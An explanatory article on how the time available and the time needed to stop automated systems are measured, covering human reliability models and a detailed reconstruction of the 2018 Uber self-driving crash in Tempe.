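# Time available and time needed to stop automated systems in documented accidents

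## What counts as time to intervene

When an automated system goes wrong, people or safety devices have limited time to stop it before it does harm. Accident investigators, reliability engineers and regulators all try to measure that time and compare it with how long a response takes, but they start measuring at different moments. In March 2018, a car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds after the software first detected her, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, after automatic commands had repeatedly pushed its nose down, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation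 Bureau's *Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ Operated by Ethiopian Airlines* (2022). In August 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market over 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In all three cases, people sat at or near the controls. Did they have enough time to intervene, when did that time start, and which part of their response used it up?

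### The window and the response

The *intervention window*, or time available, runs from a stated starting point to the last effective moment. The *last effective moment* is the latest time at which a stop would still prevent the harm, or a stated part of it. The *time needed*, which reliability analysts call "time required", is the total time that detection, diagnosis and actuation take. The *margin* is the time available minus the time needed. If it is negative, the stop comes too late.

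An invented example helps to distinguish these. In a packing hall, a conveyor belt carries cartons of glass jars. At second 0 a carton wedges against the side rail. The belt keeps running, the cartons behind pile up, and at second 90 the pile will topple and the jars will smash. At second 20 a photocell beside the belt detects that its beam has been blocked for too long. The control software waits another ten seconds, since most blockages clear by themselves, and lights a warning lamp at second 30. A worker across the hall looks round at second 45.

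*Detection* means noticing that something is wrong, whether a person or a machine does it. The photocell detects the jam at second 20, but it isn't wired to the belt's motor, so the stop has to wait until the worker notices too. *Diagnosis* means working out what is wrong and which action will stop it. This takes her 25 seconds, because she has to see which of the hall's belts the lamp belongs to and then decide to press the stop button rather than pull at the stuck carton. *Actuation* means carrying out the stop, including the time the system takes to stop doing harm after the command. She needs 8 seconds to reach the button, and the belt takes another 4 to stop. It stops at second 82, which leaves a margin of 8 seconds.

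The last effective moment is the latest time at which a stop can take effect and still prevent the harm, so the worker must press the button by second 86 for the stop to take effect by second 90. This moment also depends on the harm being prevented. If the carton at the bottom of the pile starts to crush at second 60, pressing the button at second 86 saves the pile but not that carton. The same jam therefore has two last effective moments, second 60 for the bottom carton and second 90 for the pile.

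### Where the clock starts

Nothing so far makes second 0 the right place to start the clock. It could equally well start at the photocell, the lamp, or the moment the worker looked.

| Clock starts at | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physical sign: the carton wedges (second 0) | 90 s | 82 s | 8 s |
| First machine detection: the photocell (second 20) | 70 s | 62 s | 8 s |
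| First alert to a person: the lamp (second 30) | 60 s | 52 s | 8 s |
| The person looks (second 45) | 45 s | 37 s | 8 s |

The window halves between the top row and the bottom one, although the jam is the same. The margin doesn't change, because a later start takes the same number of seconds off both the window and the time needed. Taking the two numbers from different rows gives the wrong margin. A manager who knows that the pile topples 90 seconds after a jam, and that his staff stop a belt 37 seconds after looking at it, will conclude that he has 53 seconds to spare when he has 8.

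The starting point also affects which stage seems slow. If the count starts at the jam, detection takes up more than half of the response, and the delay seems to come mainly from the photocell and the software's ten-second wait. If it starts at the worker's glance, the response includes no detection time and diagnosis takes up two thirds of it, so the delay seems to come mainly from the worker.

Published methods also involve a choice about what counts as time available. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) sets out how staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate the chance that people will fail at a safety task. The "system time window" runs from the event, such as a reactor shutdown, until the action is "no longer beneficial", for example because the reactor core has suffered damage.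 Time available is this window minus the delay before the system has produced a cue and the operators have acknowledged it. Time required is cognition time (detection, understanding and decision-making) plus execution time, which includes walking to the equipment and putting on protective gear.

In the packing hall, the delay would take up the first 45 seconds. Strictly, the method would also end the response when the worker has pressed the button, so the 4 seconds the belt takes to run down would be subtracted from the time available instead of added to the response. That makes 41 seconds available and 33 required, with the same 8 to spare. Counting this way is sensible for judging whether operators who have received an alarm will cope with it, but poor for explaining why nobody noticed for so long, because that explanation lies in the delay.

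The time available to intervene in the Tempe crash also depends on the starting point. It was 5.6 seconds from when the software first detected the pedestrian, 1.2 seconds from when it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path (the figure in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*), and about one second from when the human operator looked back at the road. All three figures are reasonable, but readers need to know the starting point to interpret any of them.

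### Who or what does the stopping

The worker in the packing hall has to go through all three stages to stop the belt. If the control software had cut the motor when it lit the lamp at second 30, the machine would have stopped itself, and the belt would have been still at second 34. This is much faster, but it relies on the same software that runs the belt. If that software misreads the photocell, it will neither light the lamp nor stop the belt.

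An *automatic trip* is a device that stops the system when a measurement crosses a preset limit, without waiting for a person. On the conveyor, it might be a relay that cuts the power when the motor draws too much current. If the growing pile pushes the current over the limit at second 50, the belt comes to a stop at second 54. The relay works without information about the cartons because somebody did the diagnosis in advance, when they chose the limit. The drawback is that the relay will also stop the belt when a heavy but harmless load pushes the current over the limit.

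Under the NRC's method, analysts mark each line of an event's timeline with an S for an automatic system response or an H for a human one. The method's example of an S is a safety system that injects coolant into the reactor at a pressure of 1,600 pounds per square inch. The same guidance warns that crews sometimes switch automatic systems off in the well-intentioned but wrong belief that they should. An automatic trip acts without people in the last seconds, but people still control whether it is connected.

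Designers and managers make that decision long before anything goes wrong. At Tempe, Uber's system did not brake to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, but left that to the operator. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which the NTSB said removed a layer of safety. The SEC mentions in a footnote that Knight Capital had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The order router that failed had no such shutdown.

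### Stopping the machine and stopping the harm

The packing hall example is simplified so that stopping the belt is enough to keep the jars safe. If the pile were already leaning at second 82, it could topple even with the belt stopped, and someone would have to hold it up.

Knight Capital is the clearest real case in which stopping the system did not end the harm. When the firm stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. The loss of more than $460 million came from those positions. Anyone measuring the time Knight needed therefore has to specify whether the count ends when the orders stopped or when the harm did.

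On the Ethiopian flight, a third automatic nose-down command at 05:40:43 did not move the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that sets the aircraft's balance in pitch. The captain still could not hold the flight path, and the stabiliser was still set far more nose-down than at take-off when another automatic command moved it further, more than two and a half minutes later. Switching off the source of a disturbance does not undo its effects, so actuation has to include the time until the harm ceases.

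### Where the evidence comes from

In the packing hall example, the last effective moment is second 90 by assumption. For a real system, this number is usually the hardest to get, because it depends on what would have happened if the system had been stopped at another time.

Reliability models calculate both the time available to intervene and the time required. For a nuclear plant, analysts derive the system time window from the physics of heat and coolant flow, and they estimate the time required from walk-throughs, training exercises and interviews with experienced operators. Unlike other kinds of evidence, a model can cover an accident that has never occurred, and its author has to state when the clock starts and stops. The estimate of the time required is the weaker part. A single best estimate hides the difference between fast and slow crews, and there are few data on that difference.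 Only two of the 27 tables in the NRC's published collection of human-error data cover it, and they hold a small portion of what NRC staff had gathered. The NRC also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate parts of the method's technical basis, including ways to determine the probability that a task takes longer than the time available. A modelled margin of a few minutes therefore deserves some suspicion.

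Accident reconstructions have the opposite strengths. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau rebuilt flight 302 from its flight data recorder, its cockpit voice recorder, and air traffic control's radar recordings and transcripts, and could time most events to the second. The crew were in real danger, and nobody had told them to expect a fault. But recordings can't show exactly when someone understands a problem. At 05:40:50 the captain told his first officer that they had a flight control problem. He had noticed by then that something was wrong, but we can't tell from his words when he noticed or what he thought the problem was. Recordings also can't establish what a quicker response would have achieved. The NTSB's judgement that an attentive operator at Tempe "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe is an inference.

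Reconstructions also change as investigators work. Phoenix New Times, quoting the NTSB's preliminary report, put the first sensor contact at Tempe at six seconds before impact and the software's determination that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. Such early figures continue to circulate after the final report has replaced them. A worker who stops the belt in time rarely causes an inquiry, so the available reconstructions mostly show negative margins and can't be used to estimate how common those margins are.

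Experiments can put many people through the same fault from a known starting point, so they give a spread of response times instead of one. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, for instance, tests which of 13 statistical distributions fit the time that nuclear operators take to complete elementary steps, and compares students with professionals. Such results are hard to apply to accidents. Volunteers in a simulator know that something is going to happen, which probably shortens detection more than any other stage, and the time needed for familiar steps is a poor guide to how long a surprised crew needs to work out which steps to take.

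Rules and drills are another kind of evidence. A rule records what its writers required, and sometimes what they thought people could do. The American national standard "Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions" covers this subject for nuclear engineers, and the NRC reviewed it when writing its guidance on how people perform during plant fires. The crudest kind of rule is a *fixed time-to-stop requirement*, which sets one time limit for stopping a system, whatever the situation. Suppose the packing hall had a 60-second limit. The worker would meet it if the time were counted from the lamp (52 seconds) but not from the jam (82 seconds), though the jars are safe either way. If taller cartons toppled at second 70 instead of second 90, she would still meet the limit counted from the lamp, but she would stop the belt 12 seconds too late.

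Some rules don't specify how many minutes people should have to stop a faulty system. The market access rule that applied to Knight Capital at the time of its accident instead requires firms to have controls that block orders once they would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, which comes close to requiring an automatic trip. The SEC found that Knight had not complied with the rule, so the text of a rule is weak evidence of what firms actually do. Drills are closer to practice because someone times the response, but participants usually know about the drill in advance, and the timing tends to start at the alarm.

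## Models that compare time available with time needed

The worker in the packing hall needed 82 of her 90 seconds, but those figures apply to one worker and one jam. A colleague might need 110 seconds, and taller cartons might topple sooner. Nuclear engineers face the same uncertainty when they judge whether a crew would act in time during an accident that has never happened. Since the 1980s they have built models that calculate the probability that the time needed will exceed the time available, instead of a single margin between the two.

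### The chance of running out of time

In the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, published as NUREG-2256, Xing and colleagues split the chance that people fail at a task into two parts. P_t is the chance that they run out of time while working at a normal pace and without complications. P_c is the chance that they make a mistake, such as misreading an instrument or choosing the wrong plan, although they have enough time. Time pressure makes mistakes more likely, so it counts towards P_c. The overall chance of failure is

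P = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

and the part that concerns time is

P_t = P(time needed > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity.

Here f(t) is the probability density of the time available, and F(t) is the chance that the crew has finished by time t. For each possible time available, the analyst takes the chance that the crew is still at work when that time runs out, then averages these chances, weighted by f(t).

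Suppose that crews need a median of 10 minutes to stop a fault and have a median of 20 minutes available. Both times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits response times because most crews cluster around a typical time and a few take far longer. The time needed has a log standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of crews take between 6 and 16 minutes. The time available has a log standard deviation of 0.3, so it is between 15 and 27 minutes in about two thirds of cases.

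If the accident leaves 30 minutes, only 1.4 per cent of crews are too slow. If it leaves 20 minutes, 8 per cent are, and if it leaves 15 minutes, 21 per cent. Averaging over all the possible windows gives about 12 per cent. There is also a shortcut. Xing and colleagues give a formula for two times that follow bell curves, and it works here on the logarithms:

P_t = 1 − Φ( ln(20/10) / √(0.5² + 0.3²) ) = 1 − Φ(1.19) ≈ 0.12

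where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A crew that typically has twice as long as it needs will still be late about 12 times in 100.

Halving the median time needed to 5 minutes cuts the chance of being late to about 0.9 per cent. Doubling the window to 40 minutes has the same effect, because only the ratio of the two medians enters the formula. If the crew also has a 2 per cent chance of making a mistake (P_c), halving its time cuts its overall chance of failure from 13.5 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. More speed beyond that point gains little, because most of the remaining chance of failure is the chance of a mistake.

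### Where the two distributions come from

Analysts usually calculate the time available. For example, they can estimate when a water tank will fall to a critical level by dividing the volume of water by the flow of the pumps that draw on it, then repeat the calculation for different starting levels and numbers of pumps. Detailed computer simulations of heat and coolant flow can handle harder cases, but Xing and colleagues warn that running several is usually too much work, except for the actions that matter most to the plant's risk. The analyst then treats the low and high estimates as two percentiles and fits a curve through them.

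Xing and colleagues suggest starting with a lognormal distribution, but they concede that there isn't enough information to recommend any particular shape and advise analysts to try others. In their example, crews typically need 20 minutes and have 30. If the time available follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of being late is 0.29 per cent (1 in 345). A Weibull distribution with the same median and 95th percentile, but more weight on unusually short times, gives 2.5 per cent (1 in 40). There isn't enough data to tell which distribution is right.

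Analysts estimate the time needed by asking operators how long the fastest and slowest crews would take, or by building up an estimate from the separate steps. Xing and colleagues describe a portable generator that a typical crew would need 30 minutes to bring into use. Highly experienced staff might take 25 minutes and less experienced staff 40. If half of all crews finish within 30 minutes and 95 per cent within 40, those two points determine the probability curve for the time needed. The method's software won't accept a single number for the time needed.

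The time needed is measured until the plant reaches the state that counts as success. If that state is a target reactor temperature, analysts have to use the time it takes to cool the reactor to that temperature, which is much longer than the time it takes to start cooling it.

Analysts fill many of the gaps with judgement. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory collected advice on estimating time available and time needed. Four NRC specialists and two from industry met online for two and a half hours, and two more industry specialists replied by email. The organisers asked them for good practice and cautions, not numerical estimates.

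### What a single number hides

Many safety studies still record a single figure for the time available and another for the time needed. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) explain in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that the figure for the time needed is typically a mean, a maximum or a 95th percentile. They argue that any such figure can hide the risk from differences among crews, plant conditions and surroundings.

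In the worked example, the mean time needed is 11.3 minutes and the 95th percentile is 22.8 minutes. If 20 minutes are available, crews have almost 9 minutes to spare based on the mean but are almost 3 minutes short based on the 95th percentile. An analyst using the mean would approve the procedure and one using the 95th percentile would reject it, but neither could work out from these figures that crews will be late 12 per cent of the time.

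Jefferson and colleagues propose starting from the spread of times rather than from single figures, though they accept that single figures "have served the industry well". Their base distribution shows how much crews differ, and is built from a large set of times that control-room operators took in simulated accidents. Analysts would then adjust the distribution for conditions that slow people down, using research on each condition.

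The result depends heavily on how much crews differ, and published values for this vary widely. Xing and colleagues repeat the laboratory's earlier recommendation of a log standard deviation of 0.28. *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (Boring, Shirley and colleagues, 2014) reports averages between 0.38 and 0.77 for different types of action. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) notes that the 95th percentile can reach six times the median, which implies a log standard deviation of about 1.09. All of these values come from the same series of simulator experiments in the 1980s. The table applies them to the worked example, with the window unchanged.

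| Median time needed | Log standard deviation | 95th percentile | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 0.28 | 16 min | 4.6% |
| 10 min | 0.50 | 23 min | 12% |
| 10 min | 0.77 | 35 min | 20% |
| 10 min | 1.09 | 60 min | 27% |
| 5 min | 0.50 | 11 min | 0.9% |

The first four rows have the same typical crew and the same two-to-one ratio. Chang's preliminary finding is that the spread is widest for control-room actions shorter than about 20 minutes and narrows for longer ones, for which a 95th percentile of twice the median seems a reasonable bound. The recommended 0.28 may therefore be too optimistic for quick responses, and also for work outside the control room, where Chang finds little data.

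There is even less evidence about how much the window varies. Xing and colleagues warn that using one fixed value for it understates the risk. In the worked example, a fixed window lowers the chance of being late only from 12 to 8 per cent, because most of the uncertainty is in how long crews take. In Xing and colleagues' own example, where both times vary little, it lowers the chance from 0.29 to 0.013 per cent. Chang, who co-wrote the method, nevertheless recommends fixed values until the NRC has better guidance. A cautious choice of fixed value can instead overstate the risk. If an analyst sets the window at 12 minutes because it is shorter than that only about one time in twenty, the formula gives a 36 per cent chance of being late.

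### Older time-reliability models

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook, includes curves that relate time to the chance of failing to diagnose a fault. Immediately after the fault, no crew has diagnosed it. The chance of failure falls as time passes and reaches zero with unlimited time. For a second fault in the same accident, the analyst adds ten minutes. The curves cover only diagnosis and don't account for the operators' expertise. Boring and colleagues point out that the timings came from a consensus of experts rather than from data, and that the literature describes them as "highly speculative".

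The Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, extended the idea to the whole response with its Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) method. An analyst estimates how long operators take to recognise a problem, diagnose it and carry out the recovery, adjusting each time for their experience, their stress and the quality of their displays and controls. The analyst then looks up the probability that they won't respond in the time available. The institute tested and improved the method with the 1980s simulator experiments at eight plants, so HCR was supported by measurements, whereas THERP relied on opinions.

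Those measurements mostly cover crews following written procedures after an accident has begun, so they are a weak guide to faults for which no procedure exists. *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2021) adds that analysts who used such methods took a single best estimate for the time available. That may be adequate for a well-understood accident, but the paper covers accidents in which the reactor core is already damaged, and nobody can say precisely how long the reactor vessel will hold.

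### Harm that grows with every minute

All of these models need a deadline. A stop before it prevents the harm and a stop after it doesn't, as with the pile of cartons. Accumulating harm has no such moment. Suppose that a burr on the conveyor's side rail scratches three jars a minute. Stopping the belt after 5 minutes is better than stopping it after 10, and however late the stop comes, it still saves the jars that haven't reached the burr. Roughly,

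loss = rate of harm × delay

where the delay is the whole time needed, from the first scratch until the belt is still.

When loss is proportional to delay, different improvements are worth making than when there is a deadline. If the time needed follows the worked example, the mean delay is 11.3 minutes and the mean loss is 34 jars. Halving the time needed halves the loss, whereas with a deadline it cut the chance of failure thirteenfold. Making an already fast crew faster barely changes the chance of missing a deadline, but it always saves jars. Slow crews increase the expected harm in both cases. With the widest spread in the table, the median delay is still 10 minutes, but the mean delay rises to 18 minutes and the mean loss to 54 jars.

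The multiplication is only a first approximation because the rate can change. If the burr worsens so that the scratching rate rises evenly from zero, a delay twice as long scratches four times as many jars. Harm can also continue after the stop, as it did for Knight Capital, whose unwanted shares could still lose money after the orders had ended.

People can turn accumulating harm into a deadline by deciding how much loss they will accept. If the packing hall's manager sets the limit at 60 jars, the belt has to stop within 20 minutes. The scratching rate is uncertain too, and if its log standard deviation is 0.3, the time available has the same distribution as in the worked example and 12 per cent of stops come after the limit. But this deadline depends on the manager's choice of 60 jars, and a stop at 21 minutes is barely worse than one at 19. Some limits are less arbitrary, such as the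 point at which a firm's losses use up its capital.

### When delay makes the stop harder

The formula for P_t assumes that the two times are independent, so a short window is no more likely than a long one to coincide with a slow response. In many accidents the two are linked. Xing and colleagues list several things that slow crews down, including bad weather, several emergencies competing for the same staff, and radiation limits on how long a worker may stay in an area. An accident that develops unusually fast could cause more than one of these. In the worked example, the chance of being late rises from 12 to 16 per cent if short windows tend to coincide with slow responses, with a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two times.

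The link can also operate within a single accident, when the fault makes its own remedy slower. For example, a fault might have a 20-minute window and a stop that takes 10 minutes if it starts at once. If delay has no effect on the stop, people can wait 10 minutes before they start. If each minute of delay adds 30 seconds to the stop, it uses up a minute and a half of the 10-minute margin, so they have to start within 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Someone who times the stop in a drill that starts promptly will measure 10 minutes and overestimate how long people can wait.

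A slow response can also leave less time for the next one. In simulator studies that Xing and colleagues cite, efficient crews left themselves more time for later actions than inefficient crews did. A crew can therefore run out of time over a series of tasks even when each task, taken alone, seems to allow enough.

Operators can increase the time available by slowing the fault. In Chang's example, a steam generator is filling with water, and operators who adjust the flow into it change how long it takes to reach the critical level. In the packing hall, if the worker halved the belt's speed at second 45 and the pile grew half as fast, she would have 90 more seconds instead of 45. A fixed window can't represent this, and Chang suggests that the problem may suit dynamic methods, which simulate the plant and the operators together. Idaho National Laboratory has taken a step towards such methods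 by using time distributions for elementary tasks to estimate how long people's actions take during an extended loss of AC power.

### What analysts have to know beforehand

To use any of these models, an analyst has to know what the accident will look like, which cue will alert the operators, and which action will end it. Suh and colleagues, for example, add the times for four stages of the response: the support team's diagnosis and decision, the work on site, the check that it succeeded, and the transport and installation of portable equipment. The distribution of a sum of lognormal times has no exact formula, so they estimate it by random sampling. Adding the median times of the stages gives too short a total, because long delays raise the sum.

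They also assume that the emergency staff take about two hours to get into position, that none of them are hurt, that instruments and communications work, and that no earthquake or tsunami has struck. The calculation therefore applies to a milder emergency than the 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved both an earthquake and a tsunami and led Korean plants to adopt portable equipment. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that damage outside the plant would lengthen the time required.

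Diagnosis is the hardest stage to time. In IDHEAS-ECA, the time needed covers only responses without cognitive errors, and starting with the wrong procedure counts under P_c. According to Chang, however, the simulator data include crews that made such errors and then recovered. Some of the spread in the measured times is therefore probably time that crews spent on errors before recovering, and an analyst who uses the data for P_t and then adds P_c may count the same errors twice.

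More time alone doesn't correct some wrong diagnoses. Boring and colleagues describe a simulation program whose virtual operators reason in one of three styles. "Hamlet" operators keep looking for confirmation long after they have enough, "Vagabond" operators jump from one diagnosis to the next, and "Garden Path" operators hold on to their first diagnosis despite the evidence against it. The THERP curve, which shows failure always becoming less likely with time, is wrong for a Garden Path crew. More time helps such a crew only if something new, such as another alarm or a colleague from outside, changes its mind.

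These models work worst for a fault that nobody has described in advance and that triggers no alarm. IDHEAS-ECA measures time available from when operators acknowledge a cue, so without a cue the formula has no value for it. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that future uses such as cybersecurity may need more detailed modelling of people's actions and circumstances. An analyst can still work backwards to find how long the window would have to be for a crew to be late only one time in a hundred. If the window's spread stays as in the worked example, the window would have to be about 2.6 times the median response time when the spread between crews is the recommended 0.28, and about 14 times when it is the widest in the table.

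## Tempe, 2018: a window of seconds

Analysts who use the reliability models have to estimate the time available and the time needed, but at Tempe investigators could measure much of both. Uber's test car logged its sensor readings, speed and planned manoeuvres, and a camera facing the driver's seat filmed the operator. The NTSB used these records to reconstruct what the software and the operator were doing in the last six seconds before the crash.

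On the evening of 18 March 2018, the software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, north along Mill Avenue. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. The times below come from the NTSB's final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
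| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
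| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; identifies an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | – | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | Brakes |

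The car was losing speed before the emergency because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of Herzberg.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gave a figure of 1.3 seconds for the emergency, which Fortune (2018) and others quoted and the final report later corrected. The preliminary report also said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected these claims too. According to it, the software could brake fairly hard if that would prevent a collision, and it sounded an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

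### Why the software didn't predict the crossing

Uber's software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It assigned a goal to objects in most classes. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and its tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already detected it.

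Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software therefore predicted either that Herzberg would stay where she was or that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. Neither prediction led to a collision, so the car did not brake. At 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in its lane, and the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan was no longer possible.

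Keeping the tracking history wouldn't have been enough by itself. At 3.9 seconds the software had classified her as a vehicle twice in a row and had some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles. It could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

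Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

### One second of deliberate delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. The software could not decelerate the car at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²; 0.71 g) or increase the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second.

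In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During this second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

If the hazard was still there after the one-second wait, the software checked whether braking within its limits would prevent a collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. At Tempe the wait ended when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. Because of a short communication delay in the data, it is unclear whether even the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

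The car gave no signal when the one-second delay started. Uber was relying on the operator to act during it, but she could only know that she was needed if she had already seen the hazard. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining this with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which left the operator as the only protection once a collision was unavoidable.

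### Stopping in 22 metres

Was it still possible to stop when the software identified the emergency? The distance that a car needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Tempe police measured the road's grip and concluded that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop. At the software's ceiling of 7 m/s² it needed about 27 metres.

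At a constant speed, the car would have covered 23 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Allowing for the slowing it recorded, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when those 1.2 seconds began. Full braking at that moment would have stopped it one or two metres short, but the hardest braking the software allowed would not have stopped it in time.

This arithmetic is idealised because it assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately. At this speed, a delay of a tenth of a second adds almost 2 metres to the stopping distance, which is about the whole margin. The limit on how fast braking could build up matters for the same reason. At 5 m/s² per second, the software would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its ceiling, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The table applies the same arithmetic to several ways of braking from 1.2 seconds before impact. Its second row uses the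 faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash and assumes that the ceiling stayed the same.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance to stop | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s² per second | 40 m | 34–35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² per second | 30 m | 22–23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 27 m | 16–18 mph |
| 0.92 g immediately | 21 m | Stops 1–2 m short |

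The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay and the rule against braking to soften a crash, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have cancelled most of the benefit. The braking rule made little difference that night, because by the time the delay ended, even full braking could have slowed the car by only about 4 mph.

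The software would have had to predict the collision about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop the car within its braking limits. At that point it was still predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

### The operator's window

The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. She could take control at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. Video shows she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She looked down for the last time about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 5 seconds later.

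The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's data show she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. The Tempe police reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, though some of their numbers differed. They counted more than 200 downward glances in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). They thought she looked up only half a second before impact, according to FenderBender's *Uber Driver Streaming Show Before Self-Driving Car Crash* (2018).

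Herzberg appears in the forward-facing video only about 2 seconds before impact, but a driver watching the road would probably have had longer to see her. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than in the video. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test made detection easier, because the officer was driving slowly and knew where to look. Still, the car was only about 107 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view between them.

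The car was still in a curve when its radar detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their lane, so the NTSB didn't assume that a good driver would have seen her then. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after she had entered the left through lane, where a driver scanning a straight road would normally look. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection. It summarised this as 2 to 4 seconds in which to notice her and start to respond.

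Both deadlines fall about 2 seconds before impact. The idealised arithmetic gives a later one, about 1.1 seconds before impact. The NTSB's version seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop from the time left before impact. That is cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. A driver who met the NTSB's deadline with perfect braking would have stopped more than 15 metres short of Herzberg. Few drivers brake perfectly, so the last effective moment for braking was probably somewhere between the two figures, neither of which allows for steering.

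The operator looked up after both deadlines had passed. She began to steer about a second later. She braked 1.7 seconds after looking up, 2.7 seconds after the NTSB's deadline and 1.8 seconds after the idealised one.

### Which stage used up the time

The software detected Herzberg early, 5.6 seconds before impact, but spent 4.4 of those seconds on diagnosis, working out that she was in the car's path. The one-second suppression that followed is harder to classify. It was partly a check on the diagnosis and partly a wait for someone else to act, but because the software had already predicted a collision, it makes more sense to count the suppression as a delay in actuation. That left 0.2 seconds, in which the car did little or nothing.

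The 5.6 seconds begin when the radar detected Herzberg. By then she had already walked about 10 feet from the median, which would take most people two or three seconds. The records are not enough to determine whether a better sensor would have detected her in that time.

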